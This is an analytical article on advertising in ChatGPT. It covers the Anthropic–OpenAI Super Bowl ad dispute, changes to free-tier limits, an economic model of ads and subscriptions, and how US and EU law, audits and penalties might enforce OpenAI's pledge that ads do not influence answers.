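
Anthropic explained its policy on ads in *Claude is a space to think*, which was still on its website in mid-October. Its example is a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for a sale. Anthropic objects even to ads in a separate box, because they reward a company for keeping people using the product.

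The policy costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions and has far fewer free users to support. Anthropic also leaves open the possibility of changing the policy, promising to be transparent about its reasons "should we need to revisit this approach". Altman called ads a "last resort" less than two years before OpenAI announced them, so a chatbot company's current policy is limited evidence of what it will do later.

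Anthropic also wants Claude to handle purchases from start to finish. It says the user, not an advertiser, should initiate any dealings with other companies. It does not say whether it would accept a commission.

### The Super Bowl dispute

In early February 2026, Anthropic released four commercials mocking ads in chatbots, two of them for the Super Bowl on 8 February, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). The commercials, titled "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation", shared the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

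In one Anthropic ad, a young man asks a muscular trainer how to get a six-pack quickly. The trainer answers like a chatbot, asks for personal details to design a workout, and then promotes shoe insoles with a discount code. Entrepreneur's *Sam Altman Rants About Anthropic’s ‘Dishonest’ and ‘Authoritarian’ Super Bowl Ads* (2026) describes another, in which a man asks for advice on talking to his mother. The reply turns into an ad for Golden Encounters, an invented dating site for meeting older women.

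Altman replied in a 4 February post on X, reproduced in Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026), that the commercials were funny but "clearly dishonest". He wrote that OpenAI's most important principle for ads ruled out exactly what the commercials showed, which he said users would reject. OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, wrote, "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control."

Altman was right about the format. In the commercials, the sponsor's message interrupts the advice, whereas the ads OpenAI launched the day after the game appeared in a labelled box below the answer. But Anthropic's scenario was plausible, because The Information had reported weeks earlier that OpenAI staff were discussing "preferential treatment" for sponsored information in answers.

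The commercials never named OpenAI. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said they were not about any company except Anthropic (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*). Her claim is hard to believe, since OpenAI had announced its ads less than three weeks before.

Both companies were also defending their business models. In Fortune (2026), the marketing professor Scott Galloway called Anthropic's promise a classic brand strategy, because OpenAI needed ads to meet its growth projections and could not easily match that promise. OpenAI aimed to earn $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

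Altman's more substantial argument was that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI had to reach billions who could not pay for subscriptions. His claim about Anthropic was an exaggeration, since Claude has a free version too. But he also claimed that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude at all in the United States. If so, free access costs OpenAI much more than it costs Anthropic, and Anthropic's example does not show that OpenAI could do without ads.

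### Did free users get more after ads began?

In January OpenAI said that ads would let more people use its tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". It later raised the usage limits for free users.

In February, free users could send ten messages every five hours to the main model, GPT-5.2 Instant, according to an unofficial guide, FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free Plan* (2026). After that, ChatGPT switched them to a weaker model with no message limit. On 6 August, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that Free and Go users would get unlimited text chats with a new default model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Both groups also got a "Think" button for harder questions. Limits remained on images, file uploads and other tools.

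The word "unlimited" makes the change sound larger than it was, since free users could already keep chatting with a weaker model. Luna is also the smallest model in its family, as Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) notes. But in OpenAI's tests on financial, medical and legal questions, Luna gave responses with at least one factual error about 62% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default.

It is much less clear that ads paid for this. OpenAI's announcement does not mention ads, and there are at least two other explanations. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* interprets the change as an attempt to keep users from leaving for Claude, Gemini and other free chatbots. Computing had also become cheaper. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cut prices for its GPT-5.6 models days earlier and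 described efficiency improvements.

Where the ads ran also doesn't show whether they paid for the new allowance. On 6 August ChatGPT had ads in only a few countries, but OpenAI did not restrict the allowance to them. It could have used US ad revenue to support free users elsewhere, or made the same change without ads. Comparing free limits just before and just after ads reached each country would give better evidence.

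Unlimited chats also create more places to show ads. A generous free version can therefore both serve users and raise revenue, so OpenAI's motive is hard to infer from its chat limits alone.

### What it costs to avoid ads

Users on the free plan can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages and fewer tools. This explicit trade is the most direct link between ads and access. The access they give up may be worth more than the ads earn, but outsiders cannot compare the two because OpenAI does not publish its exact limits.

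Go subscribers have fewer ways to avoid ads than free users. Axios reported at launch that both groups could avoid ads by accepting fewer messages, but OpenAI's help page limits that option to the free plan. To avoid ads in ordinary chats, a Go subscriber must either return to the free plan and accept its lower limits or upgrade to Plus. Temporary Chats, which do not use or update ChatGPT's memory, have no ads on any plan.

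Plus costs $20 a month in the United States, $12 more than Go, or $144 more a year. By early December ads were earning $3 billion a year, on an annualized basis, according to EconoTimes, or about $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. An American Go subscriber probably brings in more than this worldwide average, and Plus offers better models as well as removing ads. Still, the gap is so large that the upgrade price is a poor guide to what OpenAI would lose by letting Go subscribers turn ads off.

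Go has also lost some of its advantage over the free version. When it launched in the United States in January, it offered ten times as many messages, file uploads and images, and longer memory, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Introduces Lower-Priced Subscription Tier, Ads Coming Soon* (2026). Since August, both plans have had unlimited text chats with the same default model. Go subscribers now pay mainly for the other features and still see ads.

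OpenAI justifies ads in the free and Go plans as a way to keep AI accessible. That argument is stronger for the free plan. For Go, it depends on whether the price would be higher or the limits lower without ads, and OpenAI has not published figures that would show this.

### A model of ads and subscriptions

Even if ads pay for better free service, they can affect people who never see them. Ji and colleagues, from business schools at Fudan University and the University of Connecticut, examined this in October with a mathematical model of a company that sells AI subscriptions and ads.

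The company has no competitors. Its users differ only in how much they would pay for better answers, which the model represents with a number, θ, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The company cannot see anyone's θ, so it offers several plans and lets people choose. Each plan has a quality of service (q), an amount of advertising (α, from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum) and a price:

user's net benefit = θ × q × (1 − δα) − price

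Here δ is the share of quality that users lose when advertising is at its maximum. Some of the loss could come from answers that favour sponsors. But even when the answers are independent, users could lose out if they trust the assistant less or tell it less about themselves. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalization.

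The company's ad revenue and computing costs per user are:

ad revenue = λqα + r(α − α²/2)

computing cost = q²/2

The λ term makes ads more valuable when the service is better, for instance because a better model understands what the user wants to buy. The r term is income that does not depend on quality, and each extra ad adds less of it than the one before. The cost formula makes each improvement in quality more expensive than the last.

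Without ads, the company gives useful service only to the half of users with the highest θ. It could sell the others a cheap plan, but some of its best customers would switch to it. Ads can make a cheap plan worthwhile because advertisers pay for part of it and because the ads make it less attractive to people who would otherwise pay more.

### Who gains and who loses

In one of the paper's examples, δ is 0.6, λ is 0.2 and r is 0.15, and the formulas divide users into four groups. The lowest 25% see the maximum amount of advertising and get no useful service. The next 42% see just as much advertising but get useful service. Another 18% see fewer ads, and the top 15% see none.

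The table applies the formulas to one user from each group. The first number in each pair is the result if the company sells only ad-free subscriptions, and the second is the result if it can also sell ads. Useful quality is the quality that remains after the harm from ads.

| User's θ | Amount of advertising | Useful quality | Price | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
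| 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 → 0.05 | 0 → 0.02 | 0 → 0.004 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 → 0.24 | 0.31 → 0.14 | 0.063 → 0.043 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.250 → 0.213 |

The user at 0.40 gains, which fits OpenAI's argument. The user at 0.75 pays less than half the old price but loses more in quality than they save. The user at 1.00 gets the same ad-free service for about 5% more. The company can raise that price because the middle plan has become worse, so its best customers have less reason to switch to it.

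In this example, users' total net benefit falls by about a sixth, but the company's profit rises by more than users lose. With other numbers, users as a whole can gain.

Those totals may understate the case for ads. The model measures benefit by how much people would pay, so a student who badly needs help but has little money can have a low θ. The tiny gain at 0.40 might matter more to that student than the higher price matters to a well-paid subscriber.

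The predicted rise in ad-free prices has not happened for Plus, which cost $20 a month in both January and August. This is a weak test of the prediction, because OpenAI improved its models during those months and competitors limit what it can charge.

### Would fewer ads help users?

In the model, limiting ads can help users, but a ban is not always best. In one example, where ads at their maximum destroy 90% of an answer's quality, users' total benefit is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 with a ban, and 0.049 with a limit set at 78% of the maximum. A moderate limit reduces the harm from ads while leaving enough revenue to pay for service that some users would otherwise lose.

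That example assumes extremely harmful ads. With the numbers in the table, slightly tightening an unlimited policy would reduce users' total benefit, because the company would stop serving some people who pay little.

In the model, cheaper computing has a more favourable effect. The company improves its service, shows each user the same amount of advertising or less, and moves more people to ad-free plans. Ad revenue can still grow because the ads appear beside better answers. In 2026 OpenAI improved the AI model behind free ChatGPT but also expanded its ads. That does not refute the prediction, because the ad business was new and its tools and customer base were growing. In the model, that growth would encourage more ads.

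If better service raises ad revenue enough, plans can also merge. The company then gives different groups the same quality and ads, so it can no longer charge them different prices. Free and Go moved closer together in August, but they still differ in features. Ji and colleagues say that OpenAI's plans are not evidence that ads cause such a merger.

The model is useful for reasoning about these effects, but it does not estimate their size. Its numbers do not come from OpenAI's accounts, and the company in it has no rivals. In reality, a subscriber who finds Plus too expensive can try Claude or Gemini, which should make it harder for OpenAI to raise prices by making its cheaper plans worse.

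The model also does not predict that an ad-free plan will survive, because Ji and colleagues ensure that one exists by assuming that δ is greater than λ + r, meaning that ads harm users enough relative to the revenue they bring in. Without that assumption, even the users who value quality most get ads. If OpenAI keeps its answers independent and users come to trust them, δ will be small, and the company will have less financial reason to keep its promise of an ad-free plan.

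## Who could hold OpenAI to the promise?

People who stop trusting ChatGPT can switch to another chatbot, but they cannot make OpenAI disclose how it trained its models. Regulators can sometimes demand training records. They can also act against a company for making a false promise, even if the promise was voluntary.

Two hypothetical cases show how far the law reaches. In the first, a paid mention, a meal-kit firm pays OpenAI to have ChatGPT name it in taco recipes without labeling the mention as paid. In the second, a tilted model, nobody buys a mention, but OpenAI chooses between versions of its model partly by how much ad revenue they bring in, and the version it releases mentions meal kits more often as a result.

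### The American ban on deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC (2016) restated its test for deception in a policy on ads that look like other content. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect what they do or decide.

The advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes that the FTC does not have to show that the claim deceived any particular person. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, misleading even a small share of consumers can be enough. The company's motive is also irrelevant, according to *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), so OpenAI could not defend a false claim by saying that it meant well.

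How much the FTC must prove depends on how explicit the claim is. Sayyed explains that the FTC presumes an express claim is material. If a claim is only implied and its meaning isn't clear from the words, the agency needs evidence of how consumers understand it, such as a survey. Vague boasts that nobody takes literally count as puffery and are legal.

OpenAI's statement that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" is an express claim of fact. Any promise it makes about how OpenAI trains its models is closer to an implied claim, so the FTC might have to ask users what they took the statement to mean. The promise to optimize for what is "most helpful to you" is closer to puffery, because people can reasonably disagree about which of two taco recipes is more helpful.

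Companies must also have a reasonable basis for their factual claims. This requirement may be the FTC's best tool, because the agency could argue that OpenAI had no adequate grounds for saying ads didn't alter ChatGPT's answers, without having to prove that they did. OpenAI could point to its separate ad software to support the narrow reading of the pledge. To support the wide reading, it would need evidence about training and how managers choose which model to release.

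Winning such a case might not change ChatGPT's answers. The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the usual remedy for a false claim is to stop making it. OpenAI could therefore withdraw the promise and let ads keep influencing the answers. Under Section 5, the FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

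### What the FTC would have to prove about an answer

In 2002, FTC staff told search engines that failing to distinguish ads clearly from natural results could be deceptive, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. An official in the agency's advertising division later updated that guidance and asked companies to "clearly and prominently distinguish any form of advertising" (Engle, 2013). Adweek's *FTC* quotes the guidance's reasoning that people expect natural results to reflect relevance and not payment, however search engines present them.

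A paid mention in a recipe fits this reasoning well. The FTC could prove most of its case with a contract, a record of the payment and a screenshot of the unlabelled answer. A hidden payment can mislead people whatever the company has promised, so the FTC would not need the January pledge, and OpenAI could not defend itself by withdrawing it.

With a tilted model there is no contract to find. If the FTC wanted to prove that the pledge was false, it would have to show that:

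1. ChatGPT's answers differ from those it would otherwise have given;
2. advertising revenue caused the difference;
3. users understood the pledge to rule this out;
4. the difference matters to their decisions.

The first step requires a neutral model for comparison, which may not exist. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that no version of a model is neutral because developers make choices at every stage of training. The FTC could compare the new model with an older one, but OpenAI could reply that the new one suggests meal kits because users like easy dinners. An internal document showing that ad revenue influenced the decision would be strong evidence against that reply. Without one, the agency would have a statistical pattern with at least two plausible explanations.

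### Paid ranking in European consumer law

An annex to the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are illegal in all circumstances. Since 2022, point 11a has banned answering a consumer's online search query without clearly disclosing paid ads or payments made specifically to rank products higher. A regulator does not have to show that the practice affected anyone's decision.

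The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them. A list of meal kits that ChatGPT compiles from a web search would plausibly qualify. A recipe it writes without searching is less certain to qualify, because a request for dinner ideas may not be a "search query". A paid mention in the recipe could still break the directive's broader rule against hiding the commercial intent of a message.

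The 2019 law that added point 11a also treats some indirect payments as payments for ranking, including a higher commission paid in return for a better position. The law therefore covers commissions, which OpenAI's pledge about ads does not mention.

But the word "specifically" excludes most models that favor advertisers. If a meal-kit firm buys a labelled ad below the recipe and also gains a few mentions because of how OpenAI trained the model, it has not paid for those mentions.

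A European regulator could instead challenge the pledge itself, since the directive also bans false statements that are likely to affect consumers' decisions. Courts or authorities can require a company to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is insufficient. OpenAI would then have to explain how it knows that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, as it would under the American reasonable-basis rule.

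### What the Digital Services Act adds

On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online services. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and the additional duties apply by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU.

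One of those duties under the Act is to publish a repository of ads showing who paid for each ad, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. The repository could help outsiders find out whether ads influence answers, though it will not show this directly. They would know when each company began advertising in Europe and could check whether ChatGPT named it more often afterwards.

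The Act's rule on labelling each ad applies to online platforms, a separate legal category from search engines. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine therefore does not trigger that rule, and OpenAI's legal duty to label ads in ChatGPT comes mainly from consumer law.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, holds that it covers the part that retrieves information and not "the part that talks". The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service, and its decision does not appear to separate the functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider the question open, and argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. The scope of the designation determines whether these duties apply when ChatGPT writes a taco recipe without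 looking anything up.

The Act's most useful provisions against a model that favors advertisers are those on access to information. OpenAI must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and the Commission can ask it to explain how it designs and tests its algorithms. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, meaning risks to society from the service as a whole. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI Overviews take visitors away from news sites.

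Researchers would also have to present advertising influence as a systemic risk. They could point to the Act's list of risks, which includes harm to consumer protection as a fundamental right. But OpenAI could argue that a few more mentions of meal kits are too minor to qualify.

Breaking the Act can cost a company up to 6% of its annual global turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*. At OpenAI's November 2026 revenue pace, the maximum would be $3 billion, about a year of ad revenue at the December rate. However, breaking the January pledge does not in itself violate the Act.

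| Rule | Paid mention without a label | Model tilted toward advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on deception | Clearly covered | Covered if the pledge is false or lacks a reasonable basis; hard to prove |
| EU ban on undisclosed paid ranking | Covered in search results; less certain in other answers | Probably not covered, since nobody paid specifically for ranking |
| EU ban on false statements to consumers | Covered, since the pledge would be false | Covered if the pledge extends to training; OpenAI may have to produce evidence |
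| EU Digital Services Act | Audits or data requests might reveal it | The same, if it counts as a systemic risk |

### What officials have done

Six days after OpenAI announced its ads, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI, according to his office (2026).

In the letter to Altman, Markey (2026) asked whether OpenAI had made or planned any commercial agreements that would influence how ChatGPT "is trained or recommends products". He also asked what testing or auditing the company had done to ensure ChatGPT's recommendations were not misleading, and whether it would use sensitive conversations to personalize later ads. He requested written answers by 12 February, but the ads launched three days earlier.

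The questions in the senator's letter go further than most of the public debate because they cover training. But the main question is about agreements, and a company whose model favored advertisers could truthfully answer that it had made none. OpenAI also has no legal duty to answer a letter from one senator. It has since said publicly that advertisers cannot shape ChatGPT's responses, but it does not appear to have published an audit to support this.

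The FTC has stronger powers. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025, before ChatGPT had ads, it sent such orders to OpenAI and six other companies about chatbots that act as companions. Its questions included how the companies make money from engagement.

In a July 2026 draft policy, which its commissioners approved for comment by two votes to none, the FTC (2026) argued that AI companies may deceive consumers when they distort answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. The draft mainly concerns political bias. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) describes it as part of a conservative effort to use federal power against chatbots that conservatives consider biased.

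The same theory could apply to advertising. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) summarizes the draft as covering "undisclosed ideological or other objectives", and revenue is an objective. Sayyed, who criticizes much of the draft, argues that any such principle must apply regardless of the hidden aim. A case about ads would also be stronger than one about ideology, because OpenAI has made an express promise about ads, whereas the FTC infers a promise of undistorted answers from AI companies' marketing slogans.

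Even so, a tilted model would be hard to classify. The draft distinguishes deliberate steering from errors caused by the limits of the technology. OpenAI would have designed the training, but it might not have intended or noticed the tilt. The draft also lets companies avoid liability through prominent disclosure, and a policy statement of this kind does not bind anyone.

In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes the subject as safety incidents, not ads.

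Independent tests can help start an inquiry. After Columbia University's Center for Law and the Economy reported in July that Amazon's and Walmart's shopping chatbots did not consistently show where products were made, senators asked the FTC to investigate (TechSpot, *Senators urge FTC to investigate whether Amazon and Walmart chatbots obscure*, 2026). Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of whether ads change ChatGPT's answers, so a senator concerned about that has much less evidence to send to the FTC.

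### Audits and published tests

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights proposes regular independent audits of AI advertising systems. To find out whether a model favors advertisers, auditors would need to see the ad software, the signals OpenAI uses to score trial answers, the instructions it gives the model, the data that affect which sources and shops ChatGPT selects, and the figures managers saw before they approved a release.

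Such an audit could find that ad revenue counted towards a training score or appeared on a slide comparing two versions of ChatGPT. It could miss a bias that arose from something else, such as users' ratings, if those happen to favour answers that earn more. Auditors could look for such a bias by giving both versions the same few thousand requests and counting how often each one suggests buying something.

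The audit would require skilled staff and secure access to some of OpenAI's most valuable secrets. It would also have to be frequent. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model several times in 2026, so an annual audit could examine a model that few people still used. If OpenAI chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would have a conflict of interest. The yearly audits under the Digital Services Act have this weakness. They also check whether OpenAI meets its duties under that law, not whether it keeps its pledge.

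Published tests are a less expensive way to check the promise. Outsiders can compare accounts with and without ads. OpenAI could make a much more precise comparison by withholding ads from a random group of users and publishing how often each group's answers name advertisers. This would detect influence from individual ads but miss any bias toward advertisers in the model that both groups use. A company can also train its model to pass a fixed public test, so an independent body should keep some of the questions secret.

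Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest that a law could require companies to publish their system prompts. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. Publishing a prompt takes little effort because the text already exists. It would expose any instruction to favour sponsors, but it would reveal nothing about the model's training.

These groups prefer disclosure partly for constitutional reasons. They argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers, and that the government may require companies to publish facts but not to make answers neutral. An American law against biased models would probably face that objection in court. A law requiring companies to label paid mentions would be easier to defend, because whether a mention was paid for is a factual question.

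### A promise with penalties

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also proposes an explicit ban on paid influence over chatbot answers. Unlike the pledge, a ban would apply to companies that have made no such promise, and OpenAI could not withdraw it. The ban would clearly cover an advertiser paying to be mentioned in an answer. It would cover a company tilting its model to raise its own ad revenue only if the law defined influence to include decisions made for that purpose.

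Penalties deter a company only if it thinks it might be caught. Suppose tilting ChatGPT's answers toward advertisers raised OpenAI's ad revenue by 5%, or $150 million a year at the December pace. If a regulator had a 5% chance of proving it, the penalty would have to be $3 billion to cancel out the gain ($150 million ÷ 0.05). With a 50% chance, $300 million would be enough. Audits would raise the chance of proof, so audits and penalties work much better together than either alone.

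The FTC can make a promise binding through an order against a company that has broken the law. In 2022 Twitter, now X, paid $150 million after the government accused it of targeting ads with phone numbers that people had given for security. The penalty was possible because Twitter was already under an FTC order from 2011.

Even these orders may not last. X has asked the FTC to cancel its order, and Markey and two other senators objected in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *Senators Urge FTC To Reject Musk Bid To Cancel Ad-Targeting Snafu Order* (2026).

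Punishing broken promises may also lead companies to promise less. OpenAI's statement that ads do not influence answers is unusually clear, which makes it easier to enforce. A cautious lawyer might prefer vaguer wording such as "we work hard to keep answers useful". Banning every company from letting ads influence answers would remove the temptation to make vaguer promises.

### Hitzig's alternatives

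In her New York Times essay, Hitzig offered three ideas for making AI widely available without giving advertisers' money so much power.

Her first idea is a cross-subsidy. Businesses that use AI for valuable work that employees used to do would pay a surcharge, which would fund free or cheap access for everyone else. This would remove one reason to build a model that favors advertisers, though it would not detect one. Replacing the $3 billion that ads now bring in annually would take a surcharge of about 6% on the rest of OpenAI's revenue, which is roughly $47 billion a year. Part of that revenue comes from individual subscribers, so the rate for businesses would have to be higher, and some of them would move to competitors. The surcharge would have to be much larger still to replace the $100 billion that OpenAI hopes to earn from ads in 2030.

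She also suggested keeping the ads but adding binding, independent oversight of how the company uses personal data. If the overseers could see internal records and overrule managers, they could stop OpenAI from, for example, using conversations about an illness to choose ads. They would also need authority over training and releases to deal with a model that favored advertisers. OpenAI would have to give up some control over its products and accept slower decisions, which it has little commercial reason to do voluntarily.

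Her last idea is to put users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests. Its members could refuse to let OpenAI use old chats to personalize ads. OpenAI would earn less from each ad, and someone would have to pay for running the trust. OpenAI could still use contextual targeting, and the trust would have no control over how OpenAI trains its models.
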